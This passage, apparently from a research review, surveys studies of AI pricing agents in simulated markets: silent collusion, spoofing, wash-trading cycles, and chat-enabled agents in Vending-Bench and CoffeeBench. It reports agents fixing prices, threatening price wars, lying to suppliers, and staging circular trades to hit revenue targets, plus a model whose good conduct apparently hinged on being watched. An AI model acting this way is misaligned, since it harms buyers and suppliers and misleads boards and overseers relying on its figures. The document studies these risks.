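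The trained language models didn't punish deviations either. In one market, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value given in its prompt. The competitive order there was 1.41 times the value and the cartel order 1.06 times, so this rule earned about as much as a cartel. The model didn't respond to its rival's deviations, and it traded the same way when it had no rival. By Tran and Yu's formulas, the same orders would exceed the competitive level in a market with half the noise.

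Traders without the extra training also produced misleading results. None punished a rival unless Tran and Yu told it to. Those that didn't reason before answering barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise, so two Qwen3-8B traders seemed to compete fiercely in one market and to hold back more than a cartel would in another. GPT-5.5, which did reason, traded close to the competitive level.

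Traders can look like a cartel when they guess wrongly about each other. In the earlier example, a trader with no informed rival would order 6, and the best reply to an order of 6 is 3. If each trader expects the other to act as if it had no informed rival and order 6, each orders 3, which is the cartel amount.

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market. The model learned to keep its price high when trained against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against a rival that often undercut it by 10 to 25 percent. When Tran and Yu paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

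An investigator who saw only prices and profits couldn't have told the two pairs apart, because they differed only in how they responded to undercutting. The models trained against the copying rival ignored a 10 percent price cut, so the cut was profitable. The models trained against the undercutter matched it, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Even in those runs, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

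A price war would have stopped the undercutter, but no language model learned to start one unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model started one in at most 23 of about 40,000 responses to a price cut, so training had very little to reinforce. When Tran and Yu inserted a price war into one response in ten, the model learned to start them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where they had inserted one. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience.

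These results don't show that larger models would be harmless. The training was short, and Tran and Yu concede that their test could miss an agent that punishes only large or persistent deviations. As in the dispute over Q-learners' pricing, a test of one-period deviations doesn't rule out that a longer deviation would be profitable. The simulated market had a single asset and no order book. The main runs with language models also used a fixed pricing rule, so a cartel would have gained at the market maker's expense.

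### Manipulation by a single program

A program can also profit at other traders' expense without colluding. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) studied spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one doesn't intend to fill. Byrd first put a trader programmed to spoof into a simulated stock market and trained a recogniser to detect its pattern of activity. Byrd then replaced that trader with a profit-maximising agent, which learned by itself that spoofing was the best strategy. When Byrd built the recogniser into the agent's rewards, the agent avoided spoofing and stayed profitable, but earned less than it could have by spoofing. This remedy works only for kinds of manipulation that the recogniser has learned to detect.

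A trading agent that can write can also influence a market by persuading other traders. In a pump and dump, a trader promotes an asset it owns and then sells to the people it has persuaded. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) examines the related risk that a trading agent will use a language model to manipulate market sentiment.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates an institution that trades alongside 20,000 small investors. Most of the investors follow the trend. For example, after the price rises 5 percent over five days, each trend-follower has about a 57 percent chance of buying. A small neural network controls the institution, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network over 800 generations to increase the institution's return.

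The resulting strategy repeats about every 222 days. The institution buys heavily for about 26 days, then pushes the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, a practice called wash trading. It then sells gradually over 130 days and waits 28 days for the price to settle. It completed 8 to 11 cycles in 2,000 trading days, for an average return of 37.7 percent, or only about 4 percent a year, though buying and holding the asset lost 33.4 percent. The cycles persisted when Zhou and colleagues removed the price effect of wash trading, and the return rose slightly.

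Zhou and colleagues attribute the cycles to the way orders move the price. In their market, the price change is proportional to the square root of the order's size relative to normal daily volume:

| Order as a share of daily volume | Price change, square-root rule | Price change, linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 25% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| 100% | 0.80% | 0.80% |

Under the square-root rule, even a small order moves the price noticeably. If the institution buys a little more as the price rises, its purchases raise the price further, and a small disturbance grows. The growth slows as orders get larger, because each additional share then moves the price less. The institution also starts selling once it holds too much, so the market settles into a repeating cycle. Under the linear rule, small orders move the price too little to start this process, and the price drifts back to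 its usual level.

Zhou and colleagues didn't retrain the institution under the linear rule, so their claim that square-root impact is necessary rests on two simplified equations. In those equations, cycles are sustained only if the institution's capital is at least 1.31 percent of the value of the freely traded shares. Yet the trained programs made money even with 1 percent, so profitable manipulation doesn't depend on the cycles that the theory explains. Zhou and colleagues also contradict themselves about a market of only small investors, calling it stable under the linear rule in the abstract but unstable at moderate levels of herding in the main text.

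The small investors may matter less to the price cycle than the experiment's design implies. The simplified equations still produce a cycle of almost the same size when nobody follows the trend, because the institution's orders are about 140 times larger than the investors' combined demand. In the main experiment, the institution has enough capital to buy a quarter of all freely traded shares and faces no rival institution. The small investors never learn from their losses, and no regulator watches for wash trading.

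## Language models setting prices without talking to each other, 2024 to 2026

Q-learners need such long training that few firms would want to use them for pricing. A language model needs no training on the market and can set prices as soon as its owner writes a few paragraphs of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether such agents would also reach high prices, and most later experiments build on theirs. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have since adopted generative AI pricing tools.

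### High prices within 300 rounds

Fish and colleagues used Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, in which each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. In each round, an agent's prompt contains its instructions, its cost and the most any customer would pay. It also lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. The prompt doesn't give the demand formula or reveal that the rival is a program, and the agents can't exchange messages. Each agent also writes notes on its plans and insights, which go into its next prompt because the model has no memory between rounds.

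The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Each run lasted 300 rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, a run would take about two days, while many of the Q-learners would need years.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, in 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version brought profits close to the monopoly level. The other led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 0.55. Prices were also high when demand was random or when one seller's product was better.

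In February 2026 they repeated the more collusive version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit gain was only about 0.43. The gain would have been about 0.89 if both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs or between sellers. GPT-5.2 still charged more than the competitive price, but the sellers were far from coordinating as well as an effective cartel would.

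### A few words in the prompt

Both versions of the instructions make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore different strategies. The first adds a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the second adds that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, although it doesn't refer to competitors. Knowledge of undercutting doesn't explain the difference, because agents with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting usually increases sales.

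When the sellers had different prompts, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm that chose its prompt by comparing its profits with a competitor's might therefore pick the second, less collusive prompt, even though both firms earn more when both use the first.

Fish and colleagues also rewrote the second prompt to tell the agent that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Wording had a larger effect in an auction where two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. Each agent's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value with a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 percent, close to the competitive level of zero, with a reminder that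 higher bids win more often.

*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports that two-seller simulations had different outcomes in English and Portuguese. A merchant can thus raise or lower prices by accident through the choice of language, and a regulator may not be able to tell from the prompt which will happen.

### Fear of a price war

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of these came from the more collusive prompt. But a model's written reasons may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences had any effect.

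The researchers returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked the agent for a new price. Over 3,024 such tests, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes is unlikely to have caused the change. Writing about avoiding price wars therefore does raise prices, but one sentence accounts for less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

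The evidence that agents retaliate is weaker. With the more collusive prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round. With the other prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with rewards and punishments, but such small responses would hardly deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had forced a Q-learner to undercut and measured whether it lost money, but Fish and colleagues didn't run this test on their agents. The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars that their rivals were unlikely to start. If so, their prices would be supracompetitive, but their behavior would not meet the stricter definition of tacit collusion.

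### Unequal patience and unequal data

The sellers in the main experiment had the same model, instructions and information. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied each of these in the same market. They used a 32-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek and ran each setting ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

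Prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a discount factor of 0. In another setting, one of two patient agents could not see its rival's prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over competitive price | Approximate profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| One unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
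| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| Models of 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |

The last column is calculated from the demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the average price. Even when one seller was more patient than the other, the sellers kept about half of what a cartel would gain.

The theory that Keppo and colleagues used to choose these settings predicts that collusion will fail completely if either seller is impatient. But in the run they describe, the impatient agent charged 1.60 against its rival's 1.65, when a price of about 1.55 would have earned it the most in a single round. Some of the remaining increase therefore probably came from poor optimization.

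The result for unequal data fits the theory better. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut, so the rival is tempted to make one. If the chance of detection is ρ, the discount factor needed to prevent undercutting becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

As before, C, D and N are the profits from colluding, undercutting and a price war. In the market with 100 buyers, these are 300, 500 and 0, and the threshold rises from 0.40 when detection is certain to 0.57 when its probability is 50%. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent without the data kept its price at 1.60 and the other settled at 1.55.

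Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a trained Q-learner. Prices never settled. In the last round, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 percent above the competitive price if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above it if the Q-learner kept learning. The researchers conclude that the two algorithms can't interpret each other's behaviour. But the Q-learner had trained with a different partner, and trained Q-learners lose most of their high profits even when paired with another Q-learner they didn't train with. A test of mixed algorithms would have to separate the effect of mixing them from the effect of an unfamiliar partner.

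### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that more sellers eventually break up collusion, but they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as sellers enter. With the correct benchmarks, which follow from the same demand formula, the increases are larger:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Reported increase | Increase over correct benchmark |
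|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Four sellers raised prices by about as much as two did, but took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of three, though they may have settled on it because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled, and the figure for them is the lowest price in the last round, so it understates the average. In these experiments, the evidence that extra sellers slowed coordination is clearer than the evidence that they brought prices down to the competitive level.

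### Four commercial models in one market

Competing firms may buy their pricing agents from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested small commercial models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers. Each was its provider's cheapest version, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. All the models received the same instructions, and none could send messages. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models and measured the last 50 rounds.

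The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column shows buyers' welfare, scaled so that 1 is the competitive outcome and 0 is the monopoly outcome. A negative value means buyers are worse off than under a monopoly.

| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled (of 20) | Buyers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 | 0.21 |
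| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 | 0.91 |
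| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.94 |

A low profit gain doesn't always mean that sellers are competing. In most GPT-only markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers bought nothing. In four of the Gemini-only markets, prices stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents still described this price in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

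Gemini was the price leader, opening at 3.00 in every run while Claude always opened at 2.50. Both cut their prices early on and then nearly stopped reacting to undercuts, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude did so 18 percent of the time.

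DeepSeek was the most willing to cut prices, and it profited from the leader's restraint. In markets with both DeepSeek and Gemini, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85. That small gap left DeepSeek with a profit gain of 0.87 and Gemini with 0.59. When the models shared markets in pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT, whose prices kept moving at the wrong times. Lee reports the same order when all four competed, except that Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

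A regulator looking for the firm that raised prices would therefore find one that gained relatively little. The firm that profited most had only followed the leader, and followers kept their advantage because the leader rarely retaliated.

### Does diversity protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators could encourage firms to use different algorithms. Lee finds that mixing models doesn't reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

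In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices fell most clearly when sellers differed in their goals or in what they could see. Lee's sellers all had the same goal and information, so the closest comparison is Keppo and colleagues' pairing of a large and a small model, which left the price almost unchanged. In the run they describe, the large model held a steady price early on and the small one came to follow it, much as Lee's sellers followed a leader.

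But profit is a poor measure of how buyers fare when some prices overshoot the monopoly level. In Lee's results, buyers' welfare averages 0.55 across the seven mixed markets and 0.17 across the four single-model ones. In six of the seven mixtures, buyers do better than the average of the corresponding single-model markets. Lee doesn't test this difference, so it may not be reliable, but it points towards Keppo and colleagues' view.

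Keppo and colleagues' own check with GPT-5-mini shows the same problem with profits. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Making one impatient lowered the average to 2.00, still above the monopoly price. This helped buyers but raised the profit gain from about 0.14 to 0.96, because the original price had driven so many buyers away.

Mixing models therefore seems to help buyers on average, but it doesn't guarantee them a competitive price. Buyers got almost the competitive outcome when all four of Lee's models competed, but almost the monopoly outcome when Gemini competed with Claude. For most individual combinations, the effect of mixing on profits could be due to chance after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

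### When sellers share a model

Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, study two sellers that rely on the same language model. In their theory, the model has a propensity to recommend high prices and an output fidelity, which is how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. High prices can take hold only if fidelity is above a threshold.

A simplified version using the market with 100 buyers shows why a threshold can arise. In each round, the shared model leans towards a price of 10 or 8. It recommends that price to each seller with a probability equal to its fidelity, and otherwise recommends the other price. Both sellers charge the price they are given. They earn 300 each if both charge 10 and 200 each if both charge 8. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 400 and the other earns nothing. Retraining then makes the model lean more often towards whichever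 price has earned more on average.

A seller always earns more by charging 8, whatever its rival charges. But one that receives a recommendation of 10 usually faces a rival that received it too. Suppose the model leans each way half the time. With a fidelity of 0.95, the sellers get the same recommendation 90.5 percent of the time, so the average profits are

- from 10: 0.905 × 300 = 271.5
- from 8: 0.905 × 200 + 0.095 × 400 = 219

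Retraining therefore pushes the model towards 10. With a fidelity of 0.80, the sellers agree only 68 percent of the time. A recommendation of 10 then earns 204 and one of 8 earns 264, so retraining pushes the model towards 8.

In this example, the model always ends up leaning towards 8 if fidelity is below about 0.89. Above that threshold, the result depends on where the model starts. At a fidelity of 0.95, a model that initially leans towards 10 more than 12 percent of the time will eventually do so about 93 percent of the time, while one that starts below 12 percent will move towards 8.

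A firm that wants consistent recommendations for innocent reasons may push fidelity above the threshold. Neither seller punishes the other, and the pattern is easy to exploit. Once the model mostly recommends 10, a seller that ignored it and always charged 8 would earn about 377 a round instead of 284. The high price depends on sellers following the model's recommendations and on the model learning from the results. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' prompts from later training, so this mechanism can't explain the high prices they found.

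### Dividing the market by product

Firms can also limit competition by selling different goods. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), summarised by Lee, two language-model agents chose how much of two goods to produce. Each had a cost advantage in a different good. Without exchanging messages, each agent withdrew from the market for the other good.

Some specialisation would happen under competition anyway. Suppose the price of each good is 12 minus the total quantity on sale, and each firm makes its better good at a cost of 2 and the other at 4. In the competitive outcome, each firm sells 4 units of its better good and 2 of the other. Both goods sell at 6, and each firm earns 16 + 4 = 20. If each makes only its better good, it sells 5 units at 7 and earns 25. But a firm could then earn another 2.25 by selling 1.5 units in its rival's market, if the rival did not react, so a cost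 advantage alone does not explain complete withdrawal.

### Prohibitions and enforcement

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added that instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompt without explaining how to follow it. The average price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. At that price, each seller would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would want to keep the instruction. When one seller couldn't see its rival's prices, the average was 1.44, close to the competitive price. Each setting had only five runs.

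Prohibiting collusion worked less well in the market with two goods. *Institutional AI* (2026) recreates Lin and colleagues' market to test ways of governing the agents. According to Lee, the experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and of different models, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcement by a mechanism outside the agents did. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

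Differences between the two markets may explain why the instruction worked in only one. A seller that wants to avoid colluding on price can simply charge less. A producer that drops its more expensive good may just look efficient, so a general prohibition gives it less guidance. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to verify that they have.

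## Agents that can send messages: price agreements and circular trades, 2025 to 2026

Language-model sellers can reach high prices without exchanging messages, but only by watching each other. If they can send messages, one of them can propose a price.

Such an agreement isn't binding, so a seller may back it with a threat of a price war, or may not intend to keep it. Suppose that in the market with 100 buyers, a rival would otherwise charge 5. A seller can then earn at most 50 in that round, by matching that price. If it persuades the rival to charge 10 and then charges 9 itself, it earns 500. Messages make collusion easier, but they also give each seller a new way to exploit the others.

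### Auctions with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions with thirteen models from 2025. Each game had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The prompt told every agent to maximize its total profit. It also described a messaging system similar to WhatsApp, but didn't suggest what to use it for and said that agents could stay silent.

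Sellers used the channel to set minimum asking prices and to take turns at the best trades. One seller run by Grok 4 told the others to ask for 67, 68 and 68. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored them for illegality on a scale of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 to 75 percent for Grok 4. It was 51 percent for o3, 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 23 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers, reached 71 percent, compared with 26 percent for DeepSeek's V3, which doesn't. But Grok 3 Mini reached only 30 percent with its reasoning set to high, so reasoning alone can't explain the differences.

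These rates are hard to interpret. Some games mixed several models, so a model's rate depends partly on which other models were in its games. The scores also cover agreements that don't obviously raise prices. In one game, a seller run by Claude Opus 4 arranged to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. They could have traded at the same price by both naming 52. The wide gap presumably put both of them ahead of their rivals in the matching, which takes trades away from other agents but doesn't necessarily make buyers pay more. Agents still made such deals when messages could pass only between buyers and sellers.

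The prompt may also have encouraged the agents. It described each one as solely an execution algorithm, with another system handling risk checks. An agent could reasonably infer that it was not responsible for keeping within the law.

### Vending machines at the same location

The start-up Andon Labs runs a longer test, in which a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from a vending machine over a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customer complaints. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the market is close to the textbook case of identical products.

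In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals in the Arena to fix prices, according to Claude World. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the newer model still fixed prices, though less often. Opus 4.8 once considered whether someone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they left the agreed price, and told one rival that the rival would run out of money first. Such threats are rare among agents that can't write to each other. Fish and colleagues' silent sellers barely reacted to a price cut, and none of the models that Tran and Yu trained learned to start a price war unaided.

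In June, Claude Fable 5 played five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to propose price-fixing (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Despite its proposals, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals. Refusing to fix prices may be profitable, because a seller outside a price agreement can undercut its members.

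### The July agreement at $2.15

In July, Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they all had human pseudonyms. Inc. Russia describes how the first agreement failed. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification, although it had broken the agreement first. The management accepted complaints throughout the round but never acted on any.

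In such a market, a machine can gain a lot by cutting its price by one cent. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. If only one machine cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns $57.60. Once the others match it, each earns $19.20, only 1.5 percent less than under the agreement. If the price cuts stop there, buyers still pay almost as much as they would if every machine kept the agreement.

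The table combines Inc. Russia's account with the balances that TechFeed gives for the July round.

| Model | Part in the price agreements | Agreements broken | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed the $2.15 floor | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its runs | 11 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Joined agreements | 1 | about $3,200 |

The counts don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more agreements has more of them to break. Opus 5 tried to divide the market by type of product, and planned to undercut rivals on the most profitable items while promising to hold prices on them. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. The agents knew which day would be the last, and theory predicts that sellers who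 know this can't sustain any agreement. They kept making agreements anyway, and often broke them long before the end.

Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 comes from the single-player test, as the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page shows, but some reports attribute it to this contest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says the model finished first with that amount, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also links the figure to competitive play. The mistake makes collusion look more profitable than it was, because Opus 5 earned considerably less when it had rivals to collude with than when it played alone.

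### Fewer cartels, more lies to suppliers

The pattern changed within two months. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted in September, reports four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530 on average, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Their combined total was about 50% higher than that of the July players. The July players were different models, so this doesn't prove that collusion lowered earnings, but there is no sign that the September models earned less by avoiding it.

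However, all three lied to suppliers. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes memory lapses.

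A model that refuses to fix prices may still use messages to exploit the firms it deals with. A price agreement between sellers raises the prices customers pay, but a seller's lie to a supplier may lower them if competition forces the seller to pass on the saving.

### Selling the same coffee to each other

Two firms can also use messages to arrange trades that change only their accounts. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain of two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers. A language-model agent runs each firm, and any firm can write to and trade with any other.

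In the main runs, each agent tried to maximize its net income over 90 days. None of the eight models tested as a roaster ever traded with the rival roaster or used the message channel to contact it. The farms could sell only to these two roasters, so the two could have gained by agreeing to pay less.

Sugiura and colleagues then ran 30-day tests in which both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue. The prompt said that the board would replace an agent that missed the target, and that profit, costs and margins were irrelevant to its evaluation. No model had sold that much in 30 days without a target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they reached it through a circular trade:

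1. Roaster A sells Roaster B 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price, with payment due in 90 days.
2. Roaster B sells Roaster A 30 kilos of roasted coffee on the same terms.
3. Both lots arrive, and each firm records $30,000 of revenue.
4. Each firm owes the other $30,000. The debts cancel out, and neither falls due before the test ends.

Both roasters end with as much coffee and cash as they started with. The trade misleads anyone who takes revenue as a sign that customers are buying the product. In a real company, that would include the board, lenders and investors. Unlike an arbitrage cycle, the trade earns nobody a profit, and neither roaster deceives the other. Retailers and coffee drinkers pay no more than before.

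The two agents bargained over the price. Roaster B first suggested $800 a kilo, which would have brought each firm $24,000. Roaster A preferred $1,000, to leave a margin in case a delivery fell short.

### A partner that declines

A circular trade needs a second firm, so Sugiura and colleagues kept GPT-6 Astra as Roaster A and varied the model that ran Roaster B. They also tested a net-income target of $8,000. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, that included a circular trade at an inflated price.

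| Model running Roaster B | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation of stock | Net-income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet had the same revenue target as Astra but turned down the exchange on the first day because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". These runs don't show whether Sonnet would have proposed such a trade itself, since Astra was always the other roaster.

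A circular trade can inflate profit because of how accountants treat stock. In one run, the two Astra agents sold each other a kilo of green coffee for $12,000. Each had paid about $7 for the kilo it sold, so each recorded a profit of $11,993. The kilo each received went on its books as an asset worth $12,000 and would become an expense only when the firm sold or used it. Both firms therefore passed the $8,000 target. A week later, Roaster B turned away both retailers' orders because filling them would have meant roasting the $12,000 kilo first.

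Revaluing stock at market prices on the last day removes most of this profit, because the firm has to write the kilo down to a few dollars. The trades then became rare, but the two Astra agents looked for another way to profit. Near the end, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. An auditor who relied on the revaluation alone would have missed these sales.

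Adding one sentence to the revenue prompt worked better. Sugiura and colleagues tested two versions: a warning that an external auditor would report any trade not at a market price, and a statement that revenue without economic substance is fraud. Either sentence eliminated the inflated circular trades in all three runs. Average revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, short of the target. The revenue target still led to losses, because the agents now sold real coffee below cost. Roaster A lost an average of $2,065 with the warning and $3,896 with the fraud statement, compared with a profit of $187 with neither.

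In *Institutional AI*, by contrast, telling agents not to collude made no difference. The sentences in CoffeeBench describe the forbidden trades precisely, which may be why they worked, but three runs are too few to confirm this.

### Few runs and simulated stakes

Three refusals out of three are weak evidence of a firm principle. A model that accepted half of all such proposals would refuse three in a row one time in eight. The comparison between Claude models also calls for caution. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even after adjusting for that, its rate of emails about coordination was more than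 double.

The instructions also encourage misconduct. Vending-Bench tells a model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, and CoffeeBench's board dismisses every measure except the target. A person given such instructions in a game might lie and collude without being dishonest elsewhere. But an owner could easily write a real prompt that mentions only profit, so the tests show what careless instructions could lead to. They are weaker evidence about agents that are also told to obey the law.

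Many of the models also knew they were in a simulation, which could raise or lower the rate of collusion. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it generally behaved well out of fear of the consequences. An agent with that motive might collude more where it expected nobody to look. If so, its owner could infer little from its test record about how it would behave in a real market, where no one may be reading the messages.

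However, awareness of the simulation doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. Astra and Sonnet ran roasters in the same simulated market, with the same target and threat of replacement, but Astra proposed the circular trade on the first day and Sonnet refused it.

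## Bargaining agents and the inconsistencies others can exploit, 2024 to 2026

A trader can take money from an agent whose choices are inconsistent without lying to it. Researchers have tested language models for the preference cycles that make a money pump possible. They have also run thousands of negotiations between agents, in which the same item can sell for very different prices.

### Choosing between portfolios

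Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. A typical prompt offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10 percent, and another with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. The model had to answer with only A or B.

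To look for cycles, the researchers asked each model to choose between three portfolios, two at a time. If a model chose X over Y and Y over Z, they checked whether it also chose X over Z. A model that answered at random would pass half the time. Four models always passed, and seven others passed at least 95 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 86 percent of the time, so its choices formed a cycle about one time in seven.

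Choices probably form cycles more often in harder chains of comparisons than these scores suggest. In a third of the comparisons given to the open models, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and no model got any of those wrong.

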